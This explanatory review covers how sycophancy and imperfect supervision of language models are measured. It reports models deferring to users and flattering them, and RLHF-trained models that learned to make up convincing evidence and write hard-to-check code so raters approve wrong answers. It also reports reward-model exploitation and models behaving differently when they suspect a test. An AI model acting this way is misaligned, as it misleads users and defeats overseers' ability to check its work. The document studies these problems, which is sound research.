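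The hesitant "maybe?" drew more agreement than the confident "right?" in 103 of the 106 models, by 27 percentage points on average. Bhalla and Gligorić generally found the reverse, with more certain users having more influence. Part of the gap may come from the wording, since "maybe" can suggest only that Luna might be better, and a model could accept that for both names. When Parikh changed the question to "Should I go with Luna?", which leaves less room for this reading, the gap shrank to 21 points but remained in nearly every model.

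The effect of "right?" on its own depends on the neutral question used for comparison:

| Neutral question | "Yes" to the neutral question | "Yes" with "right?" | Average effect of "right?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Is Luna the better choice?", with only Luna named | 48% | 41% | −7 points |
| The same question, with both names given | 31% | 29% | −1 point |
| "Should I go with Luna?" | 71% | 54% | −17 points |

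The three rows cover nearly the same models and the same 20 decisions. In the first row, 35 models agreed significantly less when the user added "right?", and 8 agreed significantly more. In the second, 14 agreed less and 12 agreed more, so models look about evenly divided. In the third, 81 agreed less and none agreed more.

The choice of neutral question limits how far the answers can move. When the neutral question gave both names, Claude Haiku 4.5 said "yes" only 2% of the time. Adding "right?" lowered this to 0%, which makes the model look almost unaffected. When the neutral question named one option, as in "Should I go with Luna?", adding "right?" lowered its agreement from 59% to 8%. GPT-3.5 Turbo had little room to increase its agreement on questions that named one option. It said "yes" to 91% of the neutral versions, and "right?" raised this only to 95%. When both names were given,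 "right?" raised its agreement from 56% to 85%.

Parikh also tried stating a preference without a tag, as in "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?" Agreement rose by 24 points on average and increased in 105 of the 106 models, including those that most resisted "right?" Some of this rise is defensible, since a person's preference is good evidence of which cat name will make them happy. But "right?" reveals much the same preference and lowers agreement in many models, whereas a model that was only weighing the evidence would treat the two alike. The resistant models seem to react to the form of the question, perhaps because they were trained against it, and Parikh warns that a test with fixed wording could make such models look as if they no longer defer to users.

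### What do current models do?

Parikh's tests ran until early October 2026 and include several recent models. With one option named, the effect of adding "right?" was:

| Model | Change in agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −39 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −32 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −28 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | −9 |
| Qwen 3.8-2.4T | −5 |
| Grok 4.7 | −3 |
| DeepSeek v4-Pro | +4 |

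Older models from the same companies were more often at or above zero. For example, Claude 3 Haiku was at +7 and GPT-3.5 Turbo was at +4. But recent models can still defer to a user who sounds less sure. When the user said "maybe?", Claude Fable 5 agreed 14 points more often than in the neutral condition.

A model can avoid flattering users by discouraging them, so a negative number isn't automatically good. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic writes that sycophancy "markedly improved" compared with Sonnet 4.6, but that "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising, became slightly more common. A test that counts only excessive agreement would record the improvement but not the increase in discouraging responses.

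Claude Haiku 4.5 shows why rates from different tests can't go into one ranking. In BASIL it moved slightly towards the user. In SWAY it moved towards the user on Reddit posts and slightly away on debate questions, and in Parikh's test it strongly resisted the word "right?" These results don't contradict one another, because the tests use different questions and define zero differently:

| Test | What it compares | What zero means |
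|---|---|---|
| Harmful switching rate | Right answers given alone with answers after a wrong claim | The user never talks the model out of a right answer |
| SWAY | Answers under opposite suggestions | The direction of the suggestion makes no difference overall |
| BASIL's user effect | The user's opinion with a third party's | The model gives both the same weight |
| ELEPHANT's Reddit posts | The model's verdict with the crowd's | The model blames everyone the crowd blamed |
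| Parikh's tag effect | "Right?" with a neutral question | The tag makes no difference on average |

The scores also use different units. A SWAY score of 0.3 means that one answer is twice as frequent under one suggestion as under the opposite one, a BASIL score of 0.3 could mean a move from 50% to 57%, and a tag effect of 30 points could mean a fall from 59% to 29%. Even with identical units, a test on facts the model knows well will produce less switching than one on close moral judgements. A model forced to give a one-word answer also can't explain both sides. Two models are comparable when they face the same questions in the same words, though checking the ranking under several wordings is safer. Parikh found that the order of models was similar under the first two neutral questions (a correlation of 0.79) but less similar under the first and third (0.56).

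Models may also behave differently in tests than in everyday use. If a model defers less when it suspects a test, its measured rate of deference will be too low, even when the questions and scoring are sound. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). In 43% of its transcripts from Anthropic's automated audit, its internal activity suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. One way to estimate the effect is to suppress the internal signs of being tested and repeat the tests. Anthropic did this for Claude Opus 4.6, and sycophancy was among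 the behaviours it examined (*System Card*, 2026).

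## Do raters reward agreement more than accuracy?

A supervisor who writes labels for a model to copy makes all of their mistakes before training starts. If the supervisor instead rates answers the model has written, their mistakes depend on those answers, and training moves the model towards whatever the supervisor approves, including wrong answers that look right.

Suppose that of the answers a model might write to a hard question, 10% are right, 20% are wrong but look right, and 70% are visibly wrong. The rater approves anything that looks right. If training teaches the model to write only the answers that look right, in the same proportions as before, approval rises from 30% to 100% and accuracy from 10% to 33%. But the rater used to catch seven of every nine wrong answers and now catches none.

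### Measuring approval against accuracy

Evaluators can look for this by comparing the change in approval with the change in accuracy. The two are linked:

approval = accuracy × (share of right answers approved) + (1 − accuracy) × (share of wrong answers approved)

Suppose a model is right half the time, and raters approve 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so they approve 60% of its answers overall. If training raises approval to 70%, the model may now be right 75% of the time, or it may be no more accurate than before, with raters now approving 60% of its wrong answers. To tell which, evaluators need the true answers and the share of wrong answers that raters approve, called the *false positive rate*.

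That rate can rise even if the model hasn't become more convincing. A model that learns to answer the easy questions makes its remaining errors on hard ones, where raters are easier to fool. A fair comparison therefore uses only questions that the model gets wrong both before and after training.

### When approval rose and accuracy did not

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison on two tasks. In the first, a model read a long story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, and gave them the story and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote programs, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each one. They could run the code and write their own tests.

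The researchers trained two models for the reading task. One was trained with a general reward model based on people's preferences between chatbot responses, and the other with a reward model based on judgements of this task. For the programming task, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests. Raters then judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether the answers were written before or after training.

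| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers approved, before → after | Raters' error rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three. With the task-specific reward model, raters did worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless. The trained reading models made up more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to check by reading, and some of its faulty programs passed every test the rater wrote.

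When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, accuracy rose and the false positive rate increased much less. This suggests the flawed reward was responsible, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

Researchers now disagree about how flawed the reward was. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models in the reading task never received the story. The model in training was given only the beginning, which in about 86% to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to write answers that sounded correct.

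A replication of the version with the general reward model used a newer language model that reasoned before answering, and gave both models the whole story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the stories cut short again, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the original decline also depended on the older model or its prompts. The original team replied that they had left information out by design, because real raters often can't check everything either.

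Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human ratings or rerun the programming task, where training had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions. People did approve more wrong answers in the original experiment, but it probably exaggerates how much ordinary training would mislead them, because a model is most likely to learn to persuade when it can't earn approval by being right.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) gives some further support. It compared a model before and after training on human feedback. The share of responses that earned the top satisfaction rating rose sharply, to more than 80%, but misleading language also became more common.

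### How far to trust a reward model

During training, a reward model stands in for the raters, and training can exploit the reward model's flaws as well as the raters'. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this by replacing the human raters with a reward model of six billion parameters, whose scores served as the reference, or "gold", scores. The researchers had it compare 100,000 pairs of responses and used most of the results to train smaller reward models, which stood in for the imperfect ones that developers use.

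They then optimised a language model's responses against a smaller reward model, using reinforcement learning and, separately, *best-of-n*, which has the language model write n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. With both methods, the smaller reward model's score kept rising, while the reference score rose at first and then fell.

They describe the reference score, R, with two formulas:

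best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's responses have moved from their original distribution. For best-of-n, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n, so choosing among more responses increases d. The constant α describes the initial gain and β the later decline. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

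With α = 1 and β = 0.2, and a reward model whose score rises by one for each unit of d, best-of-n gives:

| d | Reward model's score | Reference score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 0.80 | 3.20 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 0.00 | 5.00 |

The reference score peaks at d = α/(2β), or 2.5. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimization as the range where true reward falls as proxy reward rises, which here begins after that peak. But the gap between proxy and true reward appears much earlier. Gao and colleagues interpret it as a sign of how far training has exploited the reward model, so it can serve as a warning while responses are still improving. To use it, developers would need to collect fresh ratings during training and compare them with the reward model's predictions on the same scale.

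Larger reward models delayed and softened the decline, and more rating data also helped. The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train directly on people's preferences and found that the formula from reinforcement learning also fit these methods well, with GPT-4's verdicts as the reference.

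This warning has a serious limitation, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Their reference stands in for the raters, who can be wrong. If a model learns to write false answers that convince people, the reward model's score and the fresh ratings can rise together, leaving no gap. Wen's experiment tested for a gap between the raters' judgments and the truth, which requires knowing the correct answers.

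### How strongly do raters prefer agreement?

Raters could approve wrong answers because they miss the errors, or because they like seeing the user's view confirmed. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found early evidence for the second explanation in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of chatbot responses using 23 features, and tested which features predicted people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But no single feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful responses.

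The same researchers also collected 266 common misconceptions and had a model write persuasive responses endorsing them. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored these responses higher than a bare correction 95% of the time, partly because the false responses were polished and the corrections were blunt. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher, but on the hardest misconceptions the false response still won 45% of the time.

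People also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters didn't hold the mistaken beliefs and couldn't look anything up. They may have been unable to tell which response was true. The false responses were also unusually persuasive, because the researchers had picked the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts.

Much larger samples now suggest that the preference for agreement is weak. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade how far each response agreed with the user in three public sets of human ratings:

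| Dataset | Raters | Preferred response was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing the user | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable response about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. Some of that preference is reasonable, because users are often right. When a user's factual claim was valid, the more agreeable response won more often than it lost in all three datasets, by 14.5, 14.2 and 4.1 percentage points. If raters generally liked flattery, they should also prefer agreement when users are wrong. When users made mistaken claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable response won by 23.4 points in Chatbot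 Arena but only 3.4 in HH-RLHF, and it lost by 2.3 points in Community Alignment.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) likewise found that people chose sycophantic responses only about half the time, while language models used as judges chose them about 75% to 85% of the time. Some of the pressure towards agreement may therefore come from AI judges, which often replace human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this by training a small model with AI judges whose instructions either emphasised or played down values such as empathy and social harmony. Emphasising these values raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, while randomly chosen values sometimes raised inappropriate agreement and sometimes lowered it.

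Some ratings may not express a preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that identical content received ratings across the entire scale. Such inconsistency adds random error, so any single rating is weak evidence of what people like. A reward model can average out this error given enough ratings.

### Why a weak preference can still matter

Training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Reward models commonly convert preferences into scores, so that a response people choose 59% of the time scores ln(0.59/0.41), or 0.36, higher than its rival. Developers often also penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. The best trade-off between score and penalty is then

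new odds = old odds × exp(score difference / weight of the penalty)

With a weight of 0.1, a score difference of 0.36 multiplies the odds of the agreeable response by about 38. A model that used to agree half the time would agree about 97% of the time.

This assumes that the two responses differ only in how much they agree with the user. If raters also choose a right answer over a wrong one 70% of the time, being right adds ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, which easily outweighs the small preference for agreement when the two conflict. But when raters can't tell which answer is right, the 0.85 disappears and the preference for agreement decides the outcome. Training can therefore produce sycophancy even if raters don't value agreement more than accuracy, as long as they notice agreement more easily. This fits Sharma's finding that people chose the truth less reliably on harder misconceptions.

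Real training doesn't follow this formula exactly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that when sycophancy increases, it is often unclear whether the cause is the reward, the training algorithm or both. In the Claude 2 experiments, for example, reinforcement learning increased some forms of sycophancy, while best-of-n selection with the same reward model reduced others.

### When users rate their own conversations

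Users have more reason than hired annotators to enjoy agreement, because they judge replies to their own questions, about their own plans and opinions, while annotators usually judge somebody else's conversation. Chandna and colleagues consider this difference important and accept that optimising for user feedback has led deployed systems to mislead people.

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The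 case doesn't isolate the effect of user ratings, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment.

OpenAI's update shows how approval can mislead a developer. The update did well on the company's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update because users liked it. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would add sycophancy tests and let behaviour problems block a release even when users' ratings were good.

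In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested users' reactions in a controlled experiment. They instructed GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and compared these versions with the model's default behaviour. All four versions scored about the same on a general knowledge test. When a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer, the objective version ended with 81.9% of its answers right, the default with 59.6%, the mildly sycophantic version with 44.7% and the strongly sycophantic one with 8.7%.

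The researchers then randomly assigned 200 people to discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the versions. On five-point scales, people rated the objective version lower than the default by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. Neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default. This may have been because the default already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time, leaving little room for more agreement to raise the ratings.

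In a second study, 198 people used the versions for feedback on emails they had written, and the final emails didn't differ detectably in quality. Neither study asked people to choose between an accurate answer and a flattering one, because Naveed and Fain measured accuracy separately, on factual questions. The instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked the objective version's tone more than its corrections.

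## What can disagreement show without any true answers?

Evaluators need true answers to calculate accuracy or the error imitation rate, but not to count how often a student model and its supervisor give different answers. In the earlier example of 1,000 yes/no questions, the student and supervisor differed on 100, so their *disagreement rate*, D, is 10%.

When two answers differ, at least one is wrong, so the two error rates must add up to at least D. When two answers match, both are right or both are wrong. Matching answers therefore add equally to the two error rates, which can differ by at most D. With a for the supervisor's error rate and b for the model's,

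a + b ≥ D

|a − b| ≤ D

On yes/no questions, the earlier count of shared errors can be written as an equation:

D = a + b − 2s

where s is the share of questions that both get wrong. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, uses the same equation to compare a model with the majority answer of several models. Because shared errors lower D, choosing the model that disagrees least with the majority can reward it for making the majority's mistakes.

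If D is 10%, the model and supervisor can't both be more than 95% accurate, and the model can't be more than 10 percentage points better than its supervisor. If developers also know that the supervisor is right 80% of the time, the model's accuracy must be between 70% and 90%. Without that knowledge, very different cases remain possible:

| Supervisor's error rate | Model's error rate | Both wrong | Disagreement |
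|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 20% | 15% | 12.5% | 10% |
| 15% | 20% | 12.5% | 10% |
| 50% | 50% | 45% | 10% |

Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* that two experts who disagree can't both be perfectly accurate, but two who always agree could have any level of accuracy.

Corrada-Emmanuel uses this logic to build alarms for AI judges. The user sets a minimum accuracy, and the alarm goes off if no possible set of true answers would let every judge reach it. Suppose one judge rejects 60 of 100 programs and another rejects 20 of the same 100. They must disagree on at least 40, so at least one is wrong on 20 or more. If the user requires 85% accuracy from both, the alarm goes off, but it doesn't show which judge fell short.

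### Swapping the model and the supervisor

Swapping a and b doesn't change D, so D can't show whether the student or the supervisor is more accurate. In the original example, the supervisor was wrong on 75 of the 100 disputed questions and the student on 25. Suppose the true answer to each disputed question were reversed. Their answers wouldn't change, so an evaluator would see the same data, but the student would now be wrong on 75 and the supervisor on 25. The student would go from being 5 percentage points more accurate than its supervisor to 5 points less accurate.

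The evaluator needs outside information, such as a few true answers, another judge or a good reason to trust one side more, because more questions of the same kind wouldn't help.

### Scoring a model against imperfect labels

Knowing how accurate the labels are still leaves a wide range. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, describe a classifier that matches 90% of its test labels, when the labels themselves are 90% correct. Its true accuracy could be anywhere from 80% to 100%, depending on how many of the wrong labels it matches. With 1,000 items:

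| Wrong labels matched (of 100) | Right labels matched (of 900) | Score against the labels | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 90% | 100% |
| 50 | 850 | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 800 | 90% | 80% |

One way to choose within this range is to assume that the classifier's errors are independent of the labels' errors. If the labels are right with probability q and the classifier with probability t, they match when both are right or both are wrong:

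agreement = qt + (1 − q)(1 − t)

With q and agreement both at 90%, t comes out at 100%, the highest value in the range. Resnick and colleagues warn that this assumption is generally unsafe. It is even less safe when the student learned from the supervisor who wrote the test labels. In the original example, where the supervisor was 80% accurate and agreement was 90%, the formula gives the student an accuracy of 117%. That is impossible, so the student must share too many of its supervisor's errors for the assumption to hold.

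A model's score can even rise while its accuracy falls. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) trained a language model on tweets with up to 20% wrong labels. When the wrong labels came from realistic human mistakes, measured performance appeared to rise with the share of wrong labels, while performance on clean labels fell.

A second labeller can reveal some of the problem. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) notes that its test labels came from the same generator as its training labels and so contain the same kind of error. A model from a different family matched those test labels on 96.5% of 1,065 items, so the two labellers' error rates must add up to at least 3.5%. The paper attributes 11% of its trained model's apparent mistakes to this disagreement and the other 89% to the model itself, because both labellers agreed on those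 items. This split is reasonable only if the labellers rarely share an error.

### Estimating accuracy from separately trained copies

Developers can also train a second copy of a model and compare the two. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained pairs of classifiers of the same type on separate samples of data. The two disagreed on new items about as often as each was wrong. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that this nearly holds even when both copies see the same data. Their results for networks trained on 10,000 small photos in ten categories were:

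| What differed between the copies | Error rate | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training photos and random starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the photos only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

Arithmetic alone doesn't explain this, because two copies that are each wrong on a third of the photos could disagree on none of them, if they make identical errors, or on as many as two thirds, if they share no errors. On yes/no questions, their disagreement rate equals their error rate only when they share exactly half of their errors.

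Jiang and colleagues prove that the two rates match, on average over training runs, if the copies are *calibrated* as a group. Imagine training many copies to say whether a photo shows a cat, and take the photos that 80% of the copies call cats. If the copies are calibrated, 80% of these photos really show cats. Two randomly chosen copies disagree on them with probability

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%

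A single copy has a 20% chance of being wrong about each cat and an 80% chance of being wrong about each of the other photos, so its error rate is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 32%, the same as the disagreement rate. The two rates also match for groups of photos where a different share of the copies say "cat", so they match overall. But if only half of the photos in this group showed cats, the copies would still disagree 32% of the time, while each would be wrong 50% of the time.

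The difference between disagreement and error can't exceed a certain measure of calibration error, which was between 0.04 and 0.10 in the photo experiments. But measuring calibration requires true answers, as Jiang and colleagues acknowledge. *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (Kirsch and Gal, 2022) calls the approach circular for that reason. It also finds that calibration gets worse as the copies disagree more, so the estimate is least reliable when a warning would be most useful.

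### When the copies learn from the same supervisor

If a supervisor wrote the training labels, the copies can agree on the supervisor's errors. Copies that learn the earlier reviewer's rule against recursion agree on every program, which suggests an error rate of 0%. That is their error rate against the reviewer's labels, but they are wrong on the 20% of programs that use recursion. Jiang's theorem still holds if we replace "truth" with "the reviewer's labels", because the copies are calibrated to those labels.

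An experiment by Nakkiran and Bansal shows how systematic errors carry over from training labels to a model's predictions. They labelled photos as animals or objects, changed 30% of the cats' labels to "object", and trained a network until it fitted every label. The network then classified about 30% of new cats as objects but did well on other animals, although nobody had told it which animals were cats.

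Suppose that networks always reproduce the share of wrong labels in this way, and that each copy makes its errors on different cats at random. The rates for cats would then be:

| Cats labelled "object" by the supervisor | Disagreement between copies | Error against the supervisor's labels | Error against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42% | 42% | 30% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 18% | 18% | 90% |
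| 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Disagreement between the copies always equals their error against the supervisor's labels. Once the supervisor mislabels more than half of the cats, the copies disagree less as they get more cats wrong. A network that doesn't memorise individual labels might instead give every cat the more common label. If the supervisor mislabelled 90% of the cats, copies of that network would agree about every cat and be wrong each time.

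The supervisor's errors don't have to follow a visible category such as cats. Suppose a reviewer never accepts a faulty program but rejects 30% of correct ones at random. If a program is correct with probability p, given everything a model can tell from reading it, the reviewer accepts it with probability 0.7p, which exceeds 50% only when p is above 71%. Copies that predict the reviewer perfectly will all reject programs that have a 50% to 71% chance of being correct. Nikolaou proves a general version of this result and notes that the shift can't be detected from the copies' predictions or from more labels from the same source.

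Purely random errors cause the opposite problem. In one of Nikolaou's simulations, random flips made 15% of the labels impossible to predict. Copies of a random forest disagreed on only 1.4% of new items but failed to match 15.4% of the labels. Disagreement greatly underestimated the error rate against the labels, but it correctly indicated that the forest was close to the best possible predictor.

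Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, try to make the comparison more sensitive. They train a group of check models and mark the original model's answer as wrong when too few of them agree with it. They then retrain the check models to keep disagreeing with the marked answers, which helps find more errors. The check models need to be right where the original model is right, and either right or divided where it is wrong. If they make the same mistakes as the original model, the method overestimates accuracy, as it probably would if they all learned from one biased supervisor.

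A model with different training may be a better check. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) uses a second language model to measure how improbable the first model's answer is. On tests of knowledge, retrieval and maths, this measure was a better sign of errors than the first model's own uncertainty. Still, language models from different developers often choose the same wrong answer, so a high probability from the second model doesn't prove the answer is right.

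### The errors a student inherits

Disagreement can't generally show whether training on a supervisor's labels helps, either. *Accuracy Is Not Value* proves this for tasks where the answers are numbers and the error is the average squared difference from the truth. The result holds even if an evaluator without true answers knows the distribution of questions, several supervisors' answers and the student's exact learning rule, and can train any number of students.

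The student must be a *linear learner*, meaning that training it on an equal mixture of two supervisors' labels gives the average of the two students trained on each supervisor separately. One example is a linear final layer fitted to a network's fixed features. In the simplest case, the student is the closest match to its labels that its features allow.

The supervisor's error then splits into two parts. The student inherits the part that its features can express and filters out the rest. As in the misfit triangle, the two parts are at right angles, so their average squares add up:

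supervisor's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = inherited part + A

gain = filtered part − A

Here A is the error the student would still have after training on true answers, because its features can't fully express the truth. The student's error excludes the filtered part of its supervisor's error but includes A. The misfit result assumes that A is zero.

### Two worlds with the same data

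In the paper's example, every question has three features, u, z and v, each randomly +1 or −1. The student can use u and z but not v. Supervisor 1 answers 2u + z + v, so its student learns 2u + z, the closest match without v. In world A the true answer is ½u + v, and in world B it is −½u − v.

Because the features are independent and average zero, the average square of a sum such as 2u + z is the sum of its squared coefficients, 2² + 1². The errors are therefore:

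| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 1.5² + 1² = 3.25 | 2.5² + 1² + 2² = 11.25 |
| Its student | 1.5² + 1² + 1² = 4.25 | 2.5² + 1² + 1² = 8.25 |
| Student's gain | −1 | 3 |

In world A, the supervisor uses v correctly, and the student loses accuracy by leaving it out. In world B, the supervisor has v backwards, so the student is more accurate without it. But the supervisor's answers are the same in both worlds, as are the student's, and the difference between the two is always v.

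A second supervisor answers −2u + z − v, and its student has the opposite gains, 3 in world A and −1 in world B. The best mixture takes five eighths of its labels from supervisor 1 in world A but only three eighths in world B. Without true answers, any rule for deciding whether supervisor 1 helps will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds. If trained on true answers, the student would have an error of 1 in both worlds, lower than either supervisor's.

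The paper also identifies exactly what is missing:

gain = average of (supervisor's answer)² − average of (student's answer)² − 2 × average of [truth × (supervisor's answer − student's answer)]

The first two averages are 6 and 5 in both worlds. The last is 1 in world A and −1 in world B, so the gain is −1 in world A and 3 in world B. Only the last average is missing, and we could estimate it from a modest number of true answers.

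Comparing supervisors with one another shows how each one's error differs from the group's average error, but not what that average is. If every true answer were 3 lower and the supervisors' answers stayed the same, every supervisor's error (its answer minus the true answer) would be 3 higher, but the differences between supervisors would not change.

These formulas apply only to squared error and linear learners, so they only approximate fine-tuning a whole network. All of the paper's experiments use synthetic data, so they don't show how often real supervisors create such reversals. The underlying ambiguity is more general, though, since reversing the correct answers to the 100 disputed yes/no questions also changed who was better without changing the data.

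### Supervisors with known training rules

Developers can learn more if they know how the supervisors learned from the truth. Suppose a supervisor gives the best possible fit to the truth using only u, and its answer is 0.5u. The truth must then be 0.5u plus parts unrelated to u. With several such supervisors, the only part of the truth that remains hidden is the part that none of their features can express.

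*Accuracy Is Not Value* shows when this is enough. Each student's answers may contain a component in the hidden directions, which the paper calls *leakage*. If no student has leakage, developers can calculate every student's gain. If all students have the same leakage, developers can find the best mixture of labels but may not know whether training on it is better than using the labels directly.

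Even when supervisors are perfectly trained, their answers sometimes can't show whether a student is more accurate than its supervisor. In another pair of worlds, the truth is u + v + 2z or u + v − 2z. One supervisor can use only u and the other only v, so they answer u and v in both worlds, each with an error of 5. A student whose single feature is u − v + 2z learns from the first supervisor. Its error is 1/6 lower than the supervisor's in the first world and 2.5 higher in the second. The supervisors' answers can't distinguish the two worlds because they contain no information about z.

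The training rules also have to be exact, but supervisors that learned from limited data follow them only approximately, and developers can't check the rules without true answers. Nobody has such a rule for a human supervisor.

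## Can a third judge show whose error it was?

When a student and its supervisor disagree, a third judge can help settle who is right, even if that judge is often wrong. If the three judges' errors are *conditionally independent*, we can calculate how accurate each judge is from their agreement rates alone. Conditional independence means that once we know the true answer to a question, learning that one judge got it wrong doesn't change the probability that another did too.

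The idea comes from medicine, where a definitive diagnosis can be too costly or risky to obtain. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each observer's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. It applied the method to five anaesthetists' ratings of the same patients' fitness for surgery.

### Calculating accuracy from agreement

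Suppose judges A, B and C answer the same yes/no questions. Half of the true answers are "yes", and each judge is equally accurate on both kinds of question. We code "yes" as +1 and "no" as −1, so the product of two answers is +1 if they match and −1 if they differ. Over many questions,

average product = 2 × agreement − 1

In the same way, the average product of a judge's answers and the true answers is 2 × accuracy − 1. We can call this the judge's *edge*. It is 0 for a judge who guesses and 1 for a judge who is always right. With accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70%, the edges are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. If the errors are independent, the average product for two judges is their edges multiplied together:

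| Pair | Average product | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 74% |
| A and C | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 66% |
| B and C | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 | 62% |

An evaluator without true answers sees only the agreement rates, but can convert them to average products and work backwards. Multiplying A's two products and dividing by the remaining one cancels out B and C:

(0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64 = (A's edge)²

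A's edge is therefore 0.8 and A's accuracy is 90%. The same steps give 80% for B and 70% for C. The square root could also be −0.8, because judges with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would agree with each other just as often, so the evaluator has to assume that most of the judges do better than guessing.

Knowing each judge's accuracy doesn't always show who was wrong on a particular question. Suppose A says "yes" while B and C say "no". A's answer favours "yes" by 9 to 1. B's answer favours "no" by 4 to 1 and C's by 7 to 3, which combine to about 9.3 to 1. The chance that A is wrong is only 51%.

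With more than three judges, different trios give slightly different estimates. *Spectral* methods, such as the one in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2014), use all the pairs at once. In *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) first subtract each judge's average answer, so their method also works when most true answers are "yes" or when judges are better at one kind of question. They then look for one number per judge such that the product of any two judges' numbers matches, as closely as possible, the average product of those judges' adjusted answers.

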